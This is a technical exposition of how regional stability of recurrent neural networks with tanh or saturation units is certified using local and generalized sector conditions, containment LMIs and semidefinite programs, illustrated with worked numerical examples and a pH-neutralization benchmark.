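A network with biases usually has its equilibrium at some v* ≠ 0. There the relevant lines pass through (v*, φ(v*)) instead of the origin. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, take the lower slope from the chords to the two ends of the interval. For tanh on the interval from v* − r to v* + r it is the smaller of

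[tanh(v* + r) − tanh(v*)]/r and [tanh(v*) − tanh(v* − r)]/r.

They also allow intervals that extend further on one side. Over an ellipsoid centred at the equilibrium, each argument varies equally far in both directions, so a symmetric interval is enough.

The unit h⁺ = tanh(0.5h + 0.5) has an equilibrium where the argument of tanh is v* ≈ 0.844. For r = 1, the chord from v* to v* + 1 has slope 0.263 and the chord from v* to v* − 1 has slope 0.843, so the lower sector slope is 0.263. An unbiased unit with the same r has a lower slope of 0.762. The biased unit's slope is smaller because tanh is already flattening at v*, and the argument can move 1 further into the flat part.

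Yin and colleagues use 1 as the upper slope and remark that one can tighten it. In this example the tightest value is 0.843. Tightening matters most for small intervals. As r shrinks, the slopes of both chords approach 0.527, the slope of tanh at v*, and the unit becomes almost linear. An analysis that leaves the upper slope at 1 still covers every slope from 0.527 to 1, however small the interval.

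A stricter bound covers every equilibrium in the interval. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* bounds the slope of the chord between any two points of the interval. For tanh, the smallest such slope occurs at the end of the interval and equals 1 − tanh²(r), which is 0.420 at r = 1 and 0.071 at r = 2. The chords from the origin to the same points have slopes of 0.762 and 0.482. With the stricter bound, one calculation serves a whole range of constant set-points and also bounds the distance between two trajectories. *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025) uses the same kind of condition with the lower slope as its parameter. A slope of 0 gives a condition that holds everywhere, and raising the slope shrinks the region where it holds.

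### The circularity, and the inequality that removes it

A local sector bound is valid only while every activation function's argument stays in its interval. The ellipsoid is supposed to keep the arguments there, but the proof that the ellipsoid is invariant uses the bound.

A trajectory that starts inside the intervals can leave them, and the sector bound can then fail. For example, every trajectory of h⁺ = W tanh(h) converges to zero when W has rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). With r = 1 for both units, the state (1, 1) lies within the intervals, but the next state is (1.142, 0.381), whose first component does not. At 1.142 the ratio tanh(v)/v is 0.714, below the slope of 0.762 that the proof assumed. In *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025) point out that trajectories of continuous-time systems whose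 states stay non-negative can also leave the region where the sector holds before approaching the equilibrium, so that region is not itself a certified set.

They address this by enlarging a set of the form hᵀPh ≤ ρ step by step and testing whether V is falling at sampled points on its boundary. The test can miss points between the samples where V does not fall, and in discrete time it is not enough to test only the boundary.

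The semidefinite program can instead contain the requirement that the ellipsoid fit inside the intervals. Let cᵢ be the i-th row of C, and measure the state from the equilibrium, with the input held constant. Over the ellipsoid hᵀPh ≤ 1 the largest value of |cᵢh| is √(cᵢP⁻¹cᵢᵀ). The argument of unit i therefore stays within rᵢ exactly when

cᵢP⁻¹cᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ².

By the Schur complement, the containment condition cᵢP⁻¹cᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ², with P positive definite, is equivalent to the block matrix with rows (rᵢ², cᵢ) and (cᵢᵀ, P) being positive semidefinite. For fixed rᵢ this matrix is affine in P, so containment requires one small linear matrix inequality (LMI) for each unit.

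The main inequality changes only in its sector term. It becomes

V(h⁺) − V(h) + 2 Σ Λᵢ(wᵢ − aᵢvᵢ)(vᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all h and w that are not both zero. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of the lower slopes aᵢ, the h–h block of the earlier matrix gains the term −2CᵀΛΓC, and CᵀΛ in the h–w block becomes Cᵀ(I + Γ)Λ. Everything is still linear in P and Λ.

When both conditions hold, the proof is no longer circular, because it proceeds one step at a time and assumes nothing about later states. If the current state is in the ellipsoid, then by containment all current arguments are in their intervals, so the local sector holds at this step and the main inequality gives V(h⁺) ≤ V(h) ≤ 1. The next state is therefore also in the ellipsoid, and the same reasoning applies to it.

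A local sector bound works for the plain tanh network with weight rows (1.5, −2) and (1, −1), which the global LMI could not handle. Taking r = 1.8 for both units gives a = 0.526, and the main inequality then holds with P₀ = rows (1, −1.25) and (−1.25, 2) and Λ = diag(1.4, 2.8). The inequality still holds when P₀ and Λ are multiplied by the same positive number, so only containment determines the size of the ellipse. For the set hᵀP₀h ≤ ρ, the first unit requires 2.286ρ ≤ 3.24 and the second requires 1.143ρ ≤ 3.24. The first condition is tighter and gives ρ ≈ 1.417. The resulting invariant ellipse has half-axes of about 0.71 and 3.04, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to zero.

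Some states outside the ellipse also converge. For example, the state (1, −1) lies outside it, but one step takes it to (0.998, 0.964), which is inside.

### Fixing the intervals beforehand

Yin and colleagues study a linear plant controlled by a feed-forward network. The network has no memory, so the loop's state is the plant's state. With one hidden layer, the loop has the common form, where A is the plant's state matrix, B is the plant's input matrix times the output weights, and C contains the first layer's weights. With more layers, the arguments of later units also depend on the outputs of earlier ones, which adds a term in w to v.

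They choose intervals only for the first layer and calculate the others. If the outputs of one layer lie in known intervals with half-widths rⱼ, the argument of a unit in the next layer with weights yⱼ lies within Σ|yⱼ|rⱼ of its value at the interval midpoints. The containment condition is therefore needed only for the first layer.

This calculation assumes that all units in a layer can reach their extremes together, so the intervals widen from layer to layer. Suppose 32 unbiased tanh units have arguments within ±0.5 and feed a unit in the next layer through weights of ±0.1. Their outputs lie within ±0.462, and the next unit's argument lies within ±1.48. The lower sector slope falls from 0.924 in the first layer to 0.609 in the second.

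In one example, Yin and colleagues balance an inverted pendulum with a controller that has two hidden layers of 32 tanh units, and they set every first-layer interval to ±0.5. They treat the plant's own nonlinearity the same way. For angles up to 2.5 radians, θ − sin θ lies between 0 and 0.7606θ, so the ellipsoid must also keep the angle in that range. In a second example, a network steers a car around a bend of constant curvature, so the equilibrium is not at zero, and the intervals extend 0.4 on each side of it. In both cases the ellipsoid is an inner estimate of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium.

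Fixing the intervals in advance leaves a single SDP to solve, but the result depends on the intervals chosen. In the two-unit network above, r = 0.5 with the same P₀ gives an ellipse with 1/13 of the area. With r = 2 the lower slope is 0.482, and P₀ no longer satisfies the main inequality, which requires a slope of at least 0.506 for this matrix. With r = 3 no P works, because the lower slope is 0.332 and the network is unstable when the first unit has slope 1 and the second has slope 0.332.

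A first solution can also be used to choose better intervals. The second unit of that network reaches only 1.27 on the ellipse, although its interval allows 1.8. Cutting the interval to 1.28 raises the unit's lower slope from 0.526 to about 0.67. The old P remains feasible, so solving again gives an ellipse at least as large.

### Narrowing the sector with a parameter

La Bella and colleagues make the width of the sector part of the search. They give each unit a parameter κᵢ > 0 (written hᵢ in their paper) and require

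v(φ(v) − κ(v − φ(v))) ≥ 0.

For v ≠ 0 this is the same as φ(v)/v ≥ κ/(1 + κ), so it is a local sector bound with lower slope a = κ/(1 + κ). It holds on an interval ±r(κ) that shrinks as κ grows. The activation function determines how fast:

| κ | Lower slope | Saturation | tanh | v/(1 + \|v\|) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | ±3 | ±2.98 | ±2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | ±2 | ±1.92 | ±1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | ±1.5 | ±1.29 | ±0.5 |

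For tanh, r(κ) has no closed form, so it is found by solving tanh(r)/r = κ/(1 + κ) numerically. A certificate has to round the result down. For κ = 1, the exact limit is about 1.915, and rounding it up to 1.92 gives a ratio of 0.4989, slightly below the required one half. La Bella and colleagues check the sector condition for these three values of κ with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs.

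Their Theorem 2 works with the part of the argument that the activation removes, q = v − w. Substituting w = Ch − q into the update gives

h⁺ = Fh − Bq, with F = A + BC.

La Bella and colleagues assume that the activation has slope 1 at zero, so F is the linearization of the network at the equilibrium. Let K be the diagonal matrix of the κᵢ. The sector bound becomes qᵀΛ(Ch − (I + K)q) ≥ 0, and adding twice this term to V(h⁺) − V(h) gives a quadratic form with these blocks:

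| | h | q |
|---|---|---|
| h | FᵀPF − P | CᵀΛ − FᵀPB |
| q | ΛC − BᵀPF | BᵀPB − 2Λ(I + K) |

By Theorem 2, if this matrix is negative definite and the containment condition holds for every unit with rᵢ = r(κᵢ), then the equilibrium is locally exponentially stable, and the ellipsoid hᵀPh ≤ 1 is invariant and lies inside the equilibrium's basin of attraction.

In this form, K appears in only one block. Increasing any κᵢ makes that block more negative, so a solution of the matrix inequality remains a solution. However, it also shrinks the interval in the containment condition. For h⁺ = 1.5h − tanh(h), the matrix inequality has a solution exactly when κ > 1. Values just above 1 give nearly the full interval of about ±1.915, while κ = 2 gives only ±1.29.

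### When the condition has a solution

Lemma 6 of La Bella and colleagues shows that some choice of κ, P and Λ satisfies the conditions of Theorem 2 if and only if every eigenvalue of F has magnitude below 1.

One direction follows from setting q = 0, which leaves the block FᵀPF − P. This block must be negative definite, which is possible only if F is stable.

For the other direction, suppose that F is stable. Then some P₀ makes P₀ − F ᵀP₀F positive definite. Keep this P₀ and any positive diagonal Λ₀ fixed, and write M = CᵀΛ₀ − FᵀP₀B for the off-diagonal block. By the Schur complement, the matrix is negative definite exactly when

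R = 2Λ₀(I + K) − BᵀP₀B and P₀ − FᵀP₀F − MR⁻¹Mᵀ

are both positive definite. As the κᵢ increase, R grows without limit, so R⁻¹ tends to zero while everything else stays the same. Large enough κᵢ therefore satisfy the matrix inequality. These values fix the intervals, which may be short but are never zero. Now multiply P₀ and Λ₀ by a number μ. The matrix inequality survives, and the ellipsoid shrinks by the factor 1/√μ, so for large enough μ it fits inside all the intervals.

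Unlike the global method, the lemma allows the matrix A to be unstable and the loop to contain an integrator, provided that the linearization is stable. For control design, it is enough that some linear feedback stabilises the linearization.

However, the proof shrinks the ellipsoid until it fits and gives no lower limit on its size. For small r, tanh(r)/r is close to 1 − r²/3, so the interval for a large κ is about ±√(3/κ), or ±0.1 for κ = 300. The unit h⁺ = 1.99h − tanh(h) has F = 0.99 and requires κ > 99, which gives a certified interval of about ±0.174. This small interval is correct because the unit has two further equilibria at ±0.174, and states beyond them diverge. In a network with many units, the ellipsoid can also be small because the quadratic V and the S-procedure require a larger κ than the network itself does, so the size alone does not show whether the network or the method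 is the cause.

### Searching over the parameter

The conditions of Theorem 2 are not linear when κ is unknown, because κᵢ multiplies Λᵢ and r(κᵢ) has no simple expression, so Algorithm 1 of La Bella and colleagues splits the problem into two parts.

The first step is to find a value of κ that makes the matrix inequality solvable, ignoring containment. Treating the product of K and the multiplier matrix as a new diagonal unknown makes the inequality linear. Any solution can be rescaled, so a lower limit on the multipliers fixes the scale. The SDP then minimises the largest entry of the product, and dividing out the multipliers gives a starting value κ̄.

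The second step gives all units the same parameter, κ̄ + iΔ for i = 0, 1, 2, …, where Δ is a small increment. Each value fixes the intervals, so an ordinary SDP can find the largest ellipsoid that satisfies both conditions. Size can mean the volume or the radius of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm keeps the largest ellipsoid found.

La Bella and colleagues expect the best results near the smallest feasible κ, where the intervals are widest. With several units, a larger κ can still give better results because it relaxes the matrix inequality and allows ellipsoids of other shapes. The first step of the search minimises the product rather than κ itself, so κ̄ can lie above the smallest feasible value, and the algorithm never tries anything lower. Theorem 2 also allows a separate κᵢ for each unit, but the algorithm changes them all together, so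 if one unit needs a narrow interval, the others get narrow intervals too.

*Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* uses a variant of this search for its stricter bound on chords between any two points. It starts from the global sector and narrows it in steps only if the SDP fails. Units that keep the global sector need no containment condition. The paper notes that narrowing the units by different amounts may give less conservative results, and it suggests simulating the model on recorded data to find the directions in which shrinking the region does the least harm. Solving for everything jointly would probably be less conservative still, but that problem contains products of unknowns, and this bilinearity makes it slower to solve and numerically less reliable.

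In both searches, C fixes the orientation of the region's faces. Each unit contributes a pair of parallel faces, given by |cᵢh| ≤ rᵢ, and only the distance between them can change. La Bella and colleagues also derive a condition with a free matrix in place of C, so the solver can tilt the faces. They compare the two conditions on a model of a pH-neutralisation process.

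## Generalized sector conditions for saturation and tanh

Control engineers encountered the restriction to faces in fixed directions in loops whose actuators have limits, such as a valve that can only open so far. They removed it by replacing C with a free matrix H. Their method applies directly to saturation but needs a correction for tanh.

### Saturation and deadzone

Saturation clips its argument to the interval from −1 to 1:

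sat(v) = max(−1, min(v, 1)).

The deadzone is the part that saturation cuts off, dz(v) = v − sat(v). For example, if v = 2.5, then sat(v) = 1 and dz(v) = 1.5.

In a network with φ = sat, the removed part q = v − w from the previous section is the deadzone. Under a constant input, with the state measured from the equilibrium, the update is therefore

h⁺ = Fh − B dz(Ch), with F = A + BC.

### The condition for one unit

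Take a single unit with argument v, and let H be any row vector with n entries. Then

dz(v) · (sat(v) + Hh) ≥ 0 for every v, at every state h with |Hh| ≤ 1.

The proof has three cases. If |v| ≤ 1, the deadzone is zero and so is the product. If v > 1, the deadzone is positive, sat(v) = 1, and 1 + Hh ≥ 0 because Hh ≥ −1, so the product is non-negative. If v < −1, the deadzone is negative and −1 + Hh ≤ 0, so the product is again non-negative.

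La Bella and colleagues credit this generalized sector condition to Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech (2005), in *Antiwindup design with guaranteed regions of stability*. Anti-windup is a correction that a controller receives while its actuator is saturated. The three cases above follow Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech's proof in *Anti-Windup Design with Guaranteed Regions of Stability for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*. Their matrix G equals C + H in the notation used here. *Robust data-driven control design for linear systems subject to input saturations* (2023) defines the deadzone with the opposite sign, as sat(u) − u, which reverses the inequality. It also allows each actuator its own limit instead of 1.

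With w = sat(v), the condition becomes (v − w)(w + Hh) ≥ 0, which means that the saturated output w lies between the unclipped argument v and the linear stand-in −Hh. This holds as long as −Hh stays between −1 and 1.

Three choices of H give familiar cases:

| Choice | Resulting statement | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| H = 0 | w lies between 0 and v (global sector) | everywhere |
| H = −aC, with 0 < a < 1 | w lies between av and v (local sector) | \|v\| ≤ 1/a |
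| H = −C | w = v (no clipping) | \|v\| ≤ 1 |

The local sector bound is thus the special case in which H points along C.

### Why a free H gives more room

Any proof that uses the condition must cover w = −Hh, so the Lyapunov function V must decrease along h⁺ = (A − BH)h as well as along h⁺ = Fh. With H = 0, this is the global requirement that A be stable. With H = −aC, only the scalar a can be chosen. An unrestricted H can use any combination of the states and can leave out those that decay on their own.

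The following network has one unit and two states:

h₁⁺ = 1.5h₁ − sat(h₁ + h₂),  h₂⁺ = 0.5h₂.

The first state is unstable without the activation, and the second decays on its own. The system has equilibria at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so no certified region can extend past them along the first axis.

Choose the stand-in −Hh = ah₁, with a slightly above 0.5. Replacing the saturation with it gives h₁⁺ = (1.5 − a)h₁, which shrinks. The only containment condition is then |ah₁| ≤ 1, and it puts no limit on h₂. As a approaches 0.5, the certified ellipse approaches

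0.25h₁² + (4/9)h₂² ≤ 1,

with half-axes 2 and 1.5 and an area of 9.4. No other H gives a larger area for this network.

With H = −aC, the best ellipse has an area of only about 4.1, at a ≈ 0.56. The larger ellipse contains the state (1.6, 0.9), where the argument v is 2.5 and sat(v)/v is 0.4. A local sector bound can't cover this state, because it would need a lower slope above 0.5 to stabilise h₁. The state still moves inwards, to (1.4, 0.45), because much of v comes from h₂, which is decaying anyway.

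With a single state the advantage disappears, since H is then a number and always a multiple of C.

Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech compare the two conditions on control loops. In their first example, the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u has an input limited to ±1 and a controller with one state of its own. They find the largest β for which the square with corners (±β, ±β) fits inside the certified ellipse. The classical local sector gives β = 1.57. The free matrix gives 1.76 without anti-windup correction, and 1.92 when the solver also chooses the correction. In their second example, an aircraft model with two limited inputs, the scaling factor is 1.75 with the classical sector and 3.08 with the free matrix.

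### Keeping the search a semidefinite program

For a network with many saturated units, H has one row Hᵢ per unit. Write d for the vector of deadzones. Since sat(v) + Hh = (C + H)h − d, the main inequality becomes

V(h⁺) − V(h) + 2dᵀΛ((C + H)h − d) < 0

for all h and d that are not both zero. The term dᵀΛHh multiplies two unknowns, Λ and H, so this is not yet an LMI.

A change of variables removes the product. Let S = P⁻¹ and U = Λ⁻¹, and introduce L = HP⁻¹ = HS as a new unknown. After a Schur complement and a rescaling of rows and columns by S and U, the main inequality is equivalent to positive definiteness of the block matrix with rows

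(S, −(CS + L)ᵀ, (FS)ᵀ),  (−(CS + L), 2U, −(BU)ᵀ),  (FS, −BU, S).

The containment condition, |Hᵢh| ≤ 1 over the ellipsoid, holds exactly when the matrix with rows (S, Lᵢᵀ) and (Lᵢ, 1) is positive semidefinite, where Lᵢ is the i-th row of L. Every block is linear in S, U and L, so a single SDP can solve for the ellipsoid and L together, and H is then computed as LP.

The classical sector doesn't allow this step because it requires H = −aC, so L must equal −aCS, which is again a product of two unknowns. Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech solved the classical version of the aircraft example by fixing the slopes and solving a series of LMIs. The freedom to choose H therefore also makes the problem easier to solve, although L adds n unknowns for each unit.

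For saturation, a solution exists whenever F is stable. Setting H = −C reduces the condition to d = 0, which makes the network linear, and a small enough ellipsoid then satisfies containment. La Bella and colleagues point out that A need not be stable.

### Why the condition fails for tanh

Take v = 0.5 and a state where −Hh = 1. The saturated output is 0.5, the deadzone is zero, and the product is zero. With tanh the output is 0.462, which isn't between 0.5 and 1, and the product is

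(0.5 − 0.462)(0.462 − 1) ≈ −0.02.

Saturation leaves small arguments unchanged, but tanh shrinks every nonzero argument, so the inequality can fail for tanh even under a tighter bound on |Hh|. Whenever H is not a multiple of C, there are states arbitrarily close to the origin with 0 < v < −Hh. At these states tanh(v) is less than both v and −Hh, and the inequality fails. Only H = −aC avoids such states, because −Hh is then av, a fixed multiple of v, and the condition reduces to the local sector bound.

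### Bounding the gap with a second sector

La Bella and colleagues keep the condition for the saturation and treat the difference between saturation and the true activation as a second nonlinearity. They define the gap

ψ(v) = sat(v) − φ(v).

For the sigmoid functions they consider, φ(v) is never larger in size than sat(v) and has the same sign, so ψ(v) has the sign of v. The ratio ψ(v)/v is also bounded by some θ < 1, so the gap lies in the sector from 0 to θ:

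ψ(v)(θv − ψ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v.

This second sector holds everywhere, so it needs no containment condition. For tanh, the ratio is 1 − tanh(v)/v for v between 0 and 1, where it increases, and (1 − tanh(v))/v for v above 1, where it decreases. It therefore peaks at v = 1, which gives θ = 1 − tanh(1) ≈ 0.238406. La Bella and colleagues use 0.2384, which is slightly too small, so a rigorous certificate should round up to 0.2385. For v/(1 + |v|), they use 0.52, which is valid but slightly larger than the exact value of 0.5.

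The two nonlinearities enter the update side by side. Since v − φ(v) = dz(v) + ψ(v),

h⁺ = Fh − B dz(Ch) − Bψ(Ch).

A tanh network is thus a saturated network with an extra disturbance that grows at most in proportion to the arguments. Theorem 1 of La Bella and colleagues gives each sector its own diagonal multipliers, with inverses U and R, and collects the slopes θ in a diagonal matrix Θ. In the notation used here, it requires the following symmetric matrix to be positive definite:

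| | h | dz | ψ | h⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | S | −(CS + L)ᵀ | −(ΘCS)ᵀ | (FS)ᵀ |
| dz | −(CS + L) | 2U | 0 | −(BU)ᵀ |
| ψ | −ΘCS | 0 | 2R | −(BR)ᵀ |
| h⁺ | FS | −BU | −BR | S |

Deleting the row and column for ψ gives the condition for saturation. The containment condition on L is unchanged. If both conditions hold, the ellipsoid hᵀPh ≤ 1 is invariant, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to the equilibrium. Since all the blocks are linear in S, U, R and L, one SDP can maximise the ellipsoid, whereas sector narrowing needs a new SDP for each trial value of κ.

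### The price of a fixed slope

The substitutions dz = 0 and ψ = ΘCh make both sector terms zero. The theorem therefore requires V to fall along

h⁺ = (A + B(I − Θ)C)h

as well as along h⁺ = Fh. For tanh, the network must be stable not only when every unit has slope 1 but also when every unit has slope 0.762. Near the origin this is stricter than necessary, because the true slope of tanh there is close to 1 and the ratio ψ(v)/v is only about v²/3. The second sector allows a ratio of 0.238 for every v, however small.

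Lemma 4 of La Bella and colleagues therefore gives a weaker guarantee than their result for sector narrowing. By this lemma, the conditions have a solution for some small enough Θ if and only if F is stable. But the activation fixes Θ, so a stable linearization does not guarantee that Theorem 1 applies to a tanh network.

The units h⁺ = kh − tanh(h) with k > 1 have linearization k − 1 at the origin. The origin is therefore locally stable for k < 2, and sector narrowing finds an invariant interval for every such k. However, Theorem 1 also needs k − 0.762 < 1, so it fails for k ≥ 1.762, including the previous section's unit with k = 1.99. A smaller θ would be valid if the arguments stayed within a known interval shorter than [−1, 1], but the proof would then need a containment condition on C again.

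Even when Theorem 1 has a solution, its region need not be the larger one. The comparison below uses the unit with k = 1.5 and the two-state network from above, each with saturation and with tanh. "Fixed direction" means H = −aC for saturation and the equivalent, sector narrowing, for tanh, with the best slope in each case.

| Network | Activation | Fixed direction | Free H |
|---|---|---|---|
| h⁺ = 1.5h − φ(h) | saturation | ±2 | ±2 |
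| h⁺ = 1.5h − φ(h) | tanh | ±1.91 | ±1.35 |
| two states | saturation | area 4.1 | area 9.4 |
| two states | tanh | area 3.6 | area 3.8 or more |

For the single unit, rotating the faces gives no gain, and the second sector shortens the interval by a third. For the two-state tanh network, rotating the faces gains only slightly more than the second sector loses. Which method gives the larger region depends on how much of each unit's argument comes from states that decay on their own.

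A bias makes the second sector wider. Theorem 1 assumes an activation that passes through the origin with slope 1 and stays between −1 and 1, and the shifted activation of a biased unit meets neither condition. One can adapt the argument by clipping at the shifted limits, which are −1.688 and 0.312 for the unit h⁺ = tanh(0.5h + 0.5). The ellipsoid is symmetric, so the stand-in must stay within ±0.312. If the clipped line keeps slope 1, the gap ratio reaches about 0.58 instead of 0.238. A smaller slope would lower the ratio, but the stand-in would still have to stay within ±0.312.

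### A test on a pH-neutralization process

La Bella and colleagues tried both regional conditions on a simulated chemical benchmark whose input is the flow rate of an alkaline stream and whose output is the pH of a solution. They generated 30,000 samples at 25-second intervals while the flow rate jumped between levels from 14.35 to 16.35 mL/s. An echo state network with three tanh units, trained on 70 per cent of the data, reached a fit of 73 per cent on the rest, which was used for validation. If the fit index has its usual definition, the model's error was about a quarter of the size of the output's variation around its mean.

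The task was to design and certify a controller. The controller feeds back the network's state and adds an integrator, a fourth state that accumulates the difference between the desired and the actual pH. The network's states are not physical quantities that a sensor could measure, so a separate observer estimates them from the output. The unknown gain K appears in F and C, and substituting J = KS keeps the conditions linear, as L = HS does.

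The design also limits the H2 norm, which measures how strongly a random disturbance affects a chosen output, here a combination of the tracking error, the integrator state and the control effort. For each limit in a range, the solver looked for the gain whose invariant ellipsoid contained the largest ball.

The three conditions gave these results:

| Condition | Three units | More units |
|---|---|---|
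| Global sector | no solution | no solution reported |
| Two sectors (Theorem 1) | solved, larger region | numerical problems |
| Sector narrowing (Theorem 2) | solved, smaller region | solved up to 50 units |

La Bella and colleagues attribute the failure of the global condition to the integrator and the network's bounded output. As in any loop with integral action, A is not stable, whatever the gain.

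For both regional methods, a looser limit on the H2 norm allowed a larger region, and the two-sector design gave the larger radius at a comparable norm. In simulations of the process with a target pH of 7, controllers designed with a lower norm gave smoother responses with less overshoot.

They recommend Theorem 1 when a single quick calculation is enough, and narrowing for large networks. They suggest that exploiting sparsity, or replacing the SDP with second-order cone programs, might help both scale further.

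### What the test leaves open for larger networks

The numerical problems begin with only four units and the integrator. The two-sector design then has fewer than 70 unknowns, and semidefinite solvers routinely handle far larger problems, so size alone can't explain the failure. Poorly scaled matrices or a nearly infeasible problem are more likely causes, but the paper reports no diagnosis and doesn't establish whether a different scaling or solver would change the result. At 50 units, L alone would have 2,550 entries, and the computation added by the free matrix would start to matter.

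The success of narrowing at 50 units is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lemma 6 already guarantees a solution, possibly with a tiny ellipsoid, whenever some gain makes the linearization stable. Finding a solution therefore mainly shows that the solver can handle a problem of that size numerically. La Bella and colleagues plot radii only for the model with three units and give no region size for the larger networks, so the test cannot show whether those regions would cover the states that the network visits in operation. They also write the sizes as {3, 50}, which could mean only these two or the whole range between them.

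The test networks are also a favourable case. The internal weights of an echo state network stay random, while a fully trained network can acquire strong couplings between units, biases and several equilibria. The solver could also choose the feedback gain, which can move the eigenvalues of F to where the certificate requires them. When certifying a finished network, one has no gain to adjust, and training has already fixed the matrices A, B and C.

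The two theorems also do not cover inputs that vary from step to step. The reference in the pH loop is constant, and the ellipsoid certifies convergence to one equilibrium. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* later adds disturbances and measurement noise on the same benchmark, but it goes back to narrowing each unit's sector with one parameter instead of using a free matrix. The advantage of turning the faces therefore remains untested on this benchmark for networks with disturbances.

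## Bounded inputs in a regional certificate, and training networks to carry one

The ellipsoids of La Bella and colleagues certify convergence for networks without a varying input. A network that processes a sequence receives a new input at each step, which may push its state out of the ellipsoid.

Without input, the unit h⁺ = 1.5h − sat(h) + u converges to zero from every state strictly between −2 and 2. With a constant input of 0.25 and a starting state of 1.9, the next two states are 2.10 and 2.40, and the state grows without limit. Near the edge of the region, the unit's own dynamics move the state inwards only slightly, from 1.9 to 1.85 in this case, so an input of 0.25 pushes the state out of the region.

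### How the input size and the region limit each other

For this unit, the invariant intervals [−r, r] can be worked out by hand when |u| ≤ δ. If r ≤ 1, the saturation does not clip any state in the interval, so the update is 0.5h + u and invariance requires 0.5r + δ ≤ r, or r ≥ 2δ. If r ≥ 1, the largest next state is 1.5r − 1 + δ, which is at most r only if r ≤ 2(1 − δ).

| δ | Smallest invariant interval | Largest invariant interval |
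|---|---|---|
| 0 | the point 0 | ±2 |
| 0.1 | ±0.2 | ±1.8 |
| 0.25 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 0.4 | ±0.8 | ±1.2 |
| 0.5 | ±1 | ±1 |

The set in a regional certificate must therefore be large enough to contain the states the input can produce, and small enough to stay where the activation still restrains the state. These lower and upper limits meet at δ = 0.5, and for larger δ no bounded interval around zero is invariant. For example, under a constant input of 0.6, the state goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and 1.175, and then grows without bound in increasing steps.

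### Theorem 5 of Frank and colleagues

Frank and colleagues extend the generalized sector condition to networks with inputs. Their activation is the deadzone, so the network is

h⁺ = Ah + B dz(v) + Eu,  v = Ch + Du.

A network with saturation also takes this form once A + BC, −B and E + BD replace A, B and E.

The generalized sector condition holds for every value of v, whatever Du contributes, as long as |Hᵢh| ≤ 1 for each unit. The containment condition therefore involves only the state, not the input. A local sector bound instead restricts v, so part of each interval has to be reserved for the input.

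Let V(h) = hᵀPh, and let S = P⁻¹, U = Λ⁻¹ and L = HS as in the previous section. (Frank and colleagues write P for the matrix called S here.) Fix a number α between 0 and 1. Theorem 5 looks for S, U, L and a number s that satisfy three conditions. The first is that this symmetric matrix is negative semidefinite:

| | h | u | dz | h⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | −α²S | 0 | (CS + L)ᵀ | (AS)ᵀ |
| u | 0 | −I | Dᵀ | Eᵀ |
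| dz | CS + L | D | −2U | (BU)ᵀ |
| h⁺ | AS | E | BU | −S |

In addition, the matrix with rows (1/s², Lᵢ) and (Lᵢᵀ, S) must be positive semidefinite for every unit i, and the input bound must satisfy

δ² ≤ (1 − α²)s².

The ellipsoid V(h) ≤ s² is then invariant for every input sequence with |u| ≤ δ at each step.

Frank and colleagues omit the proofs for lack of space, but the tools from earlier sections are enough to reconstruct this one. By the Schur complement and a rescaling of rows and columns, the large matrix condition is equivalent to

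V(h⁺) − α²V(h) − |u|² + 2wᵀΛ((C + H)h + Du − w) ≤ 0

for all h, u and w. The condition on Lᵢ keeps |Hᵢh| at most 1 over the whole ellipsoid V(h) ≤ s². So if the current state is in the ellipsoid, the term with Λ is non-negative and V(h⁺) ≤ α²V(h) + |u|². As in the global method, the input condition then keeps the next state in the ellipsoid.

The two remaining conditions bound s from below and above. A larger input requires a larger s, as in the global method, where the level is δ²/(1 − α²). Containment limits how large s can be, because the ellipsoid has to fit between the faces |Hᵢh| = 1. The global method has no such upper limit, so slack in its inequalities only makes the ellipsoid larger than necessary. Here the same slack can push the required level above the limit, and then the method gives no certificate.

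For the unit above, A = 0.5 and B = C = E = 1, with D = 0. Let H = −a with a between 0.5 and 1. On |h| ≤ 1/a the deadzone lies between 0 and (1 − a)h, so the next state has size at most (1.5 − a)|h| + δ. Raising a strengthens the contraction but shortens the interval on which the condition holds. For δ = 0.25 the theorem gives the largest possible interval, ±1.5, with these values:

a = 2/3, α² = 5/6, S = 6, U = 2, L = −4, s² = 3/8.

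Containment and the input condition both hold with equality. In one dimension the theorem is not conservative, and it recovers every entry of the table except ±2, which would need α = 1. With many units it is conservative in the same ways as the global method, including that it replaces a bound on each input with a bound on discounted input energy.

### The bound on the state at every step

The ellipsoid limits the state for the largest allowed input. Theorem 5 also gives a bound that tightens when the inputs are smaller. Let λ_min and λ_max be the extreme eigenvalues of P. For every start in the ellipsoid and every k ≥ 0,

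|h_k| ≤ √(λ_max/λ_min) αᵏ|h₀| + sup|u| / √((1 − α²)λ_min),

and |h_k| never exceeds s/√λ_min. The supremum is over the inputs before step k.

With the values above, the bound is αᵏ|h₀| + 6 sup|u|, capped at 1.5. If the state starts at 1.5 and the inputs never exceed 0.1 in magnitude, the bound is about 0.84 after 20 steps and approaches 0.6, while the exact limit is 0.2. A certificate with a = 1 and α² = 0.5 would give a long-run bound of 0.2, but it covers only starting states within ±1. In several dimensions, the factor √(λ_max/λ_min) is the ratio of the longest to the shortest half-axis, so the bound on the transient is weak for a long, thin ellipsoid.

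If u = 0, the second term vanishes. The origin is then locally exponentially stable, and the ellipsoid is part of its region of attraction, as in the undriven theory.

### The global result as a special case

Setting H = 0 makes L = 0, so containment holds for every s. δ can therefore be arbitrarily large, and the state bound holds for all starting states. The main inequality becomes the global one with the ordinary sector from 0 to 1.

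When H is free, V must decrease along h⁺ = (A + B(C + H))h instead of h⁺ = (A + BC)h, so H can remove an instability that appears only at large states. This is necessary for the two-state test system of Frank and colleagues, whose A + BC is unstable.

### Training a network together with its certificate

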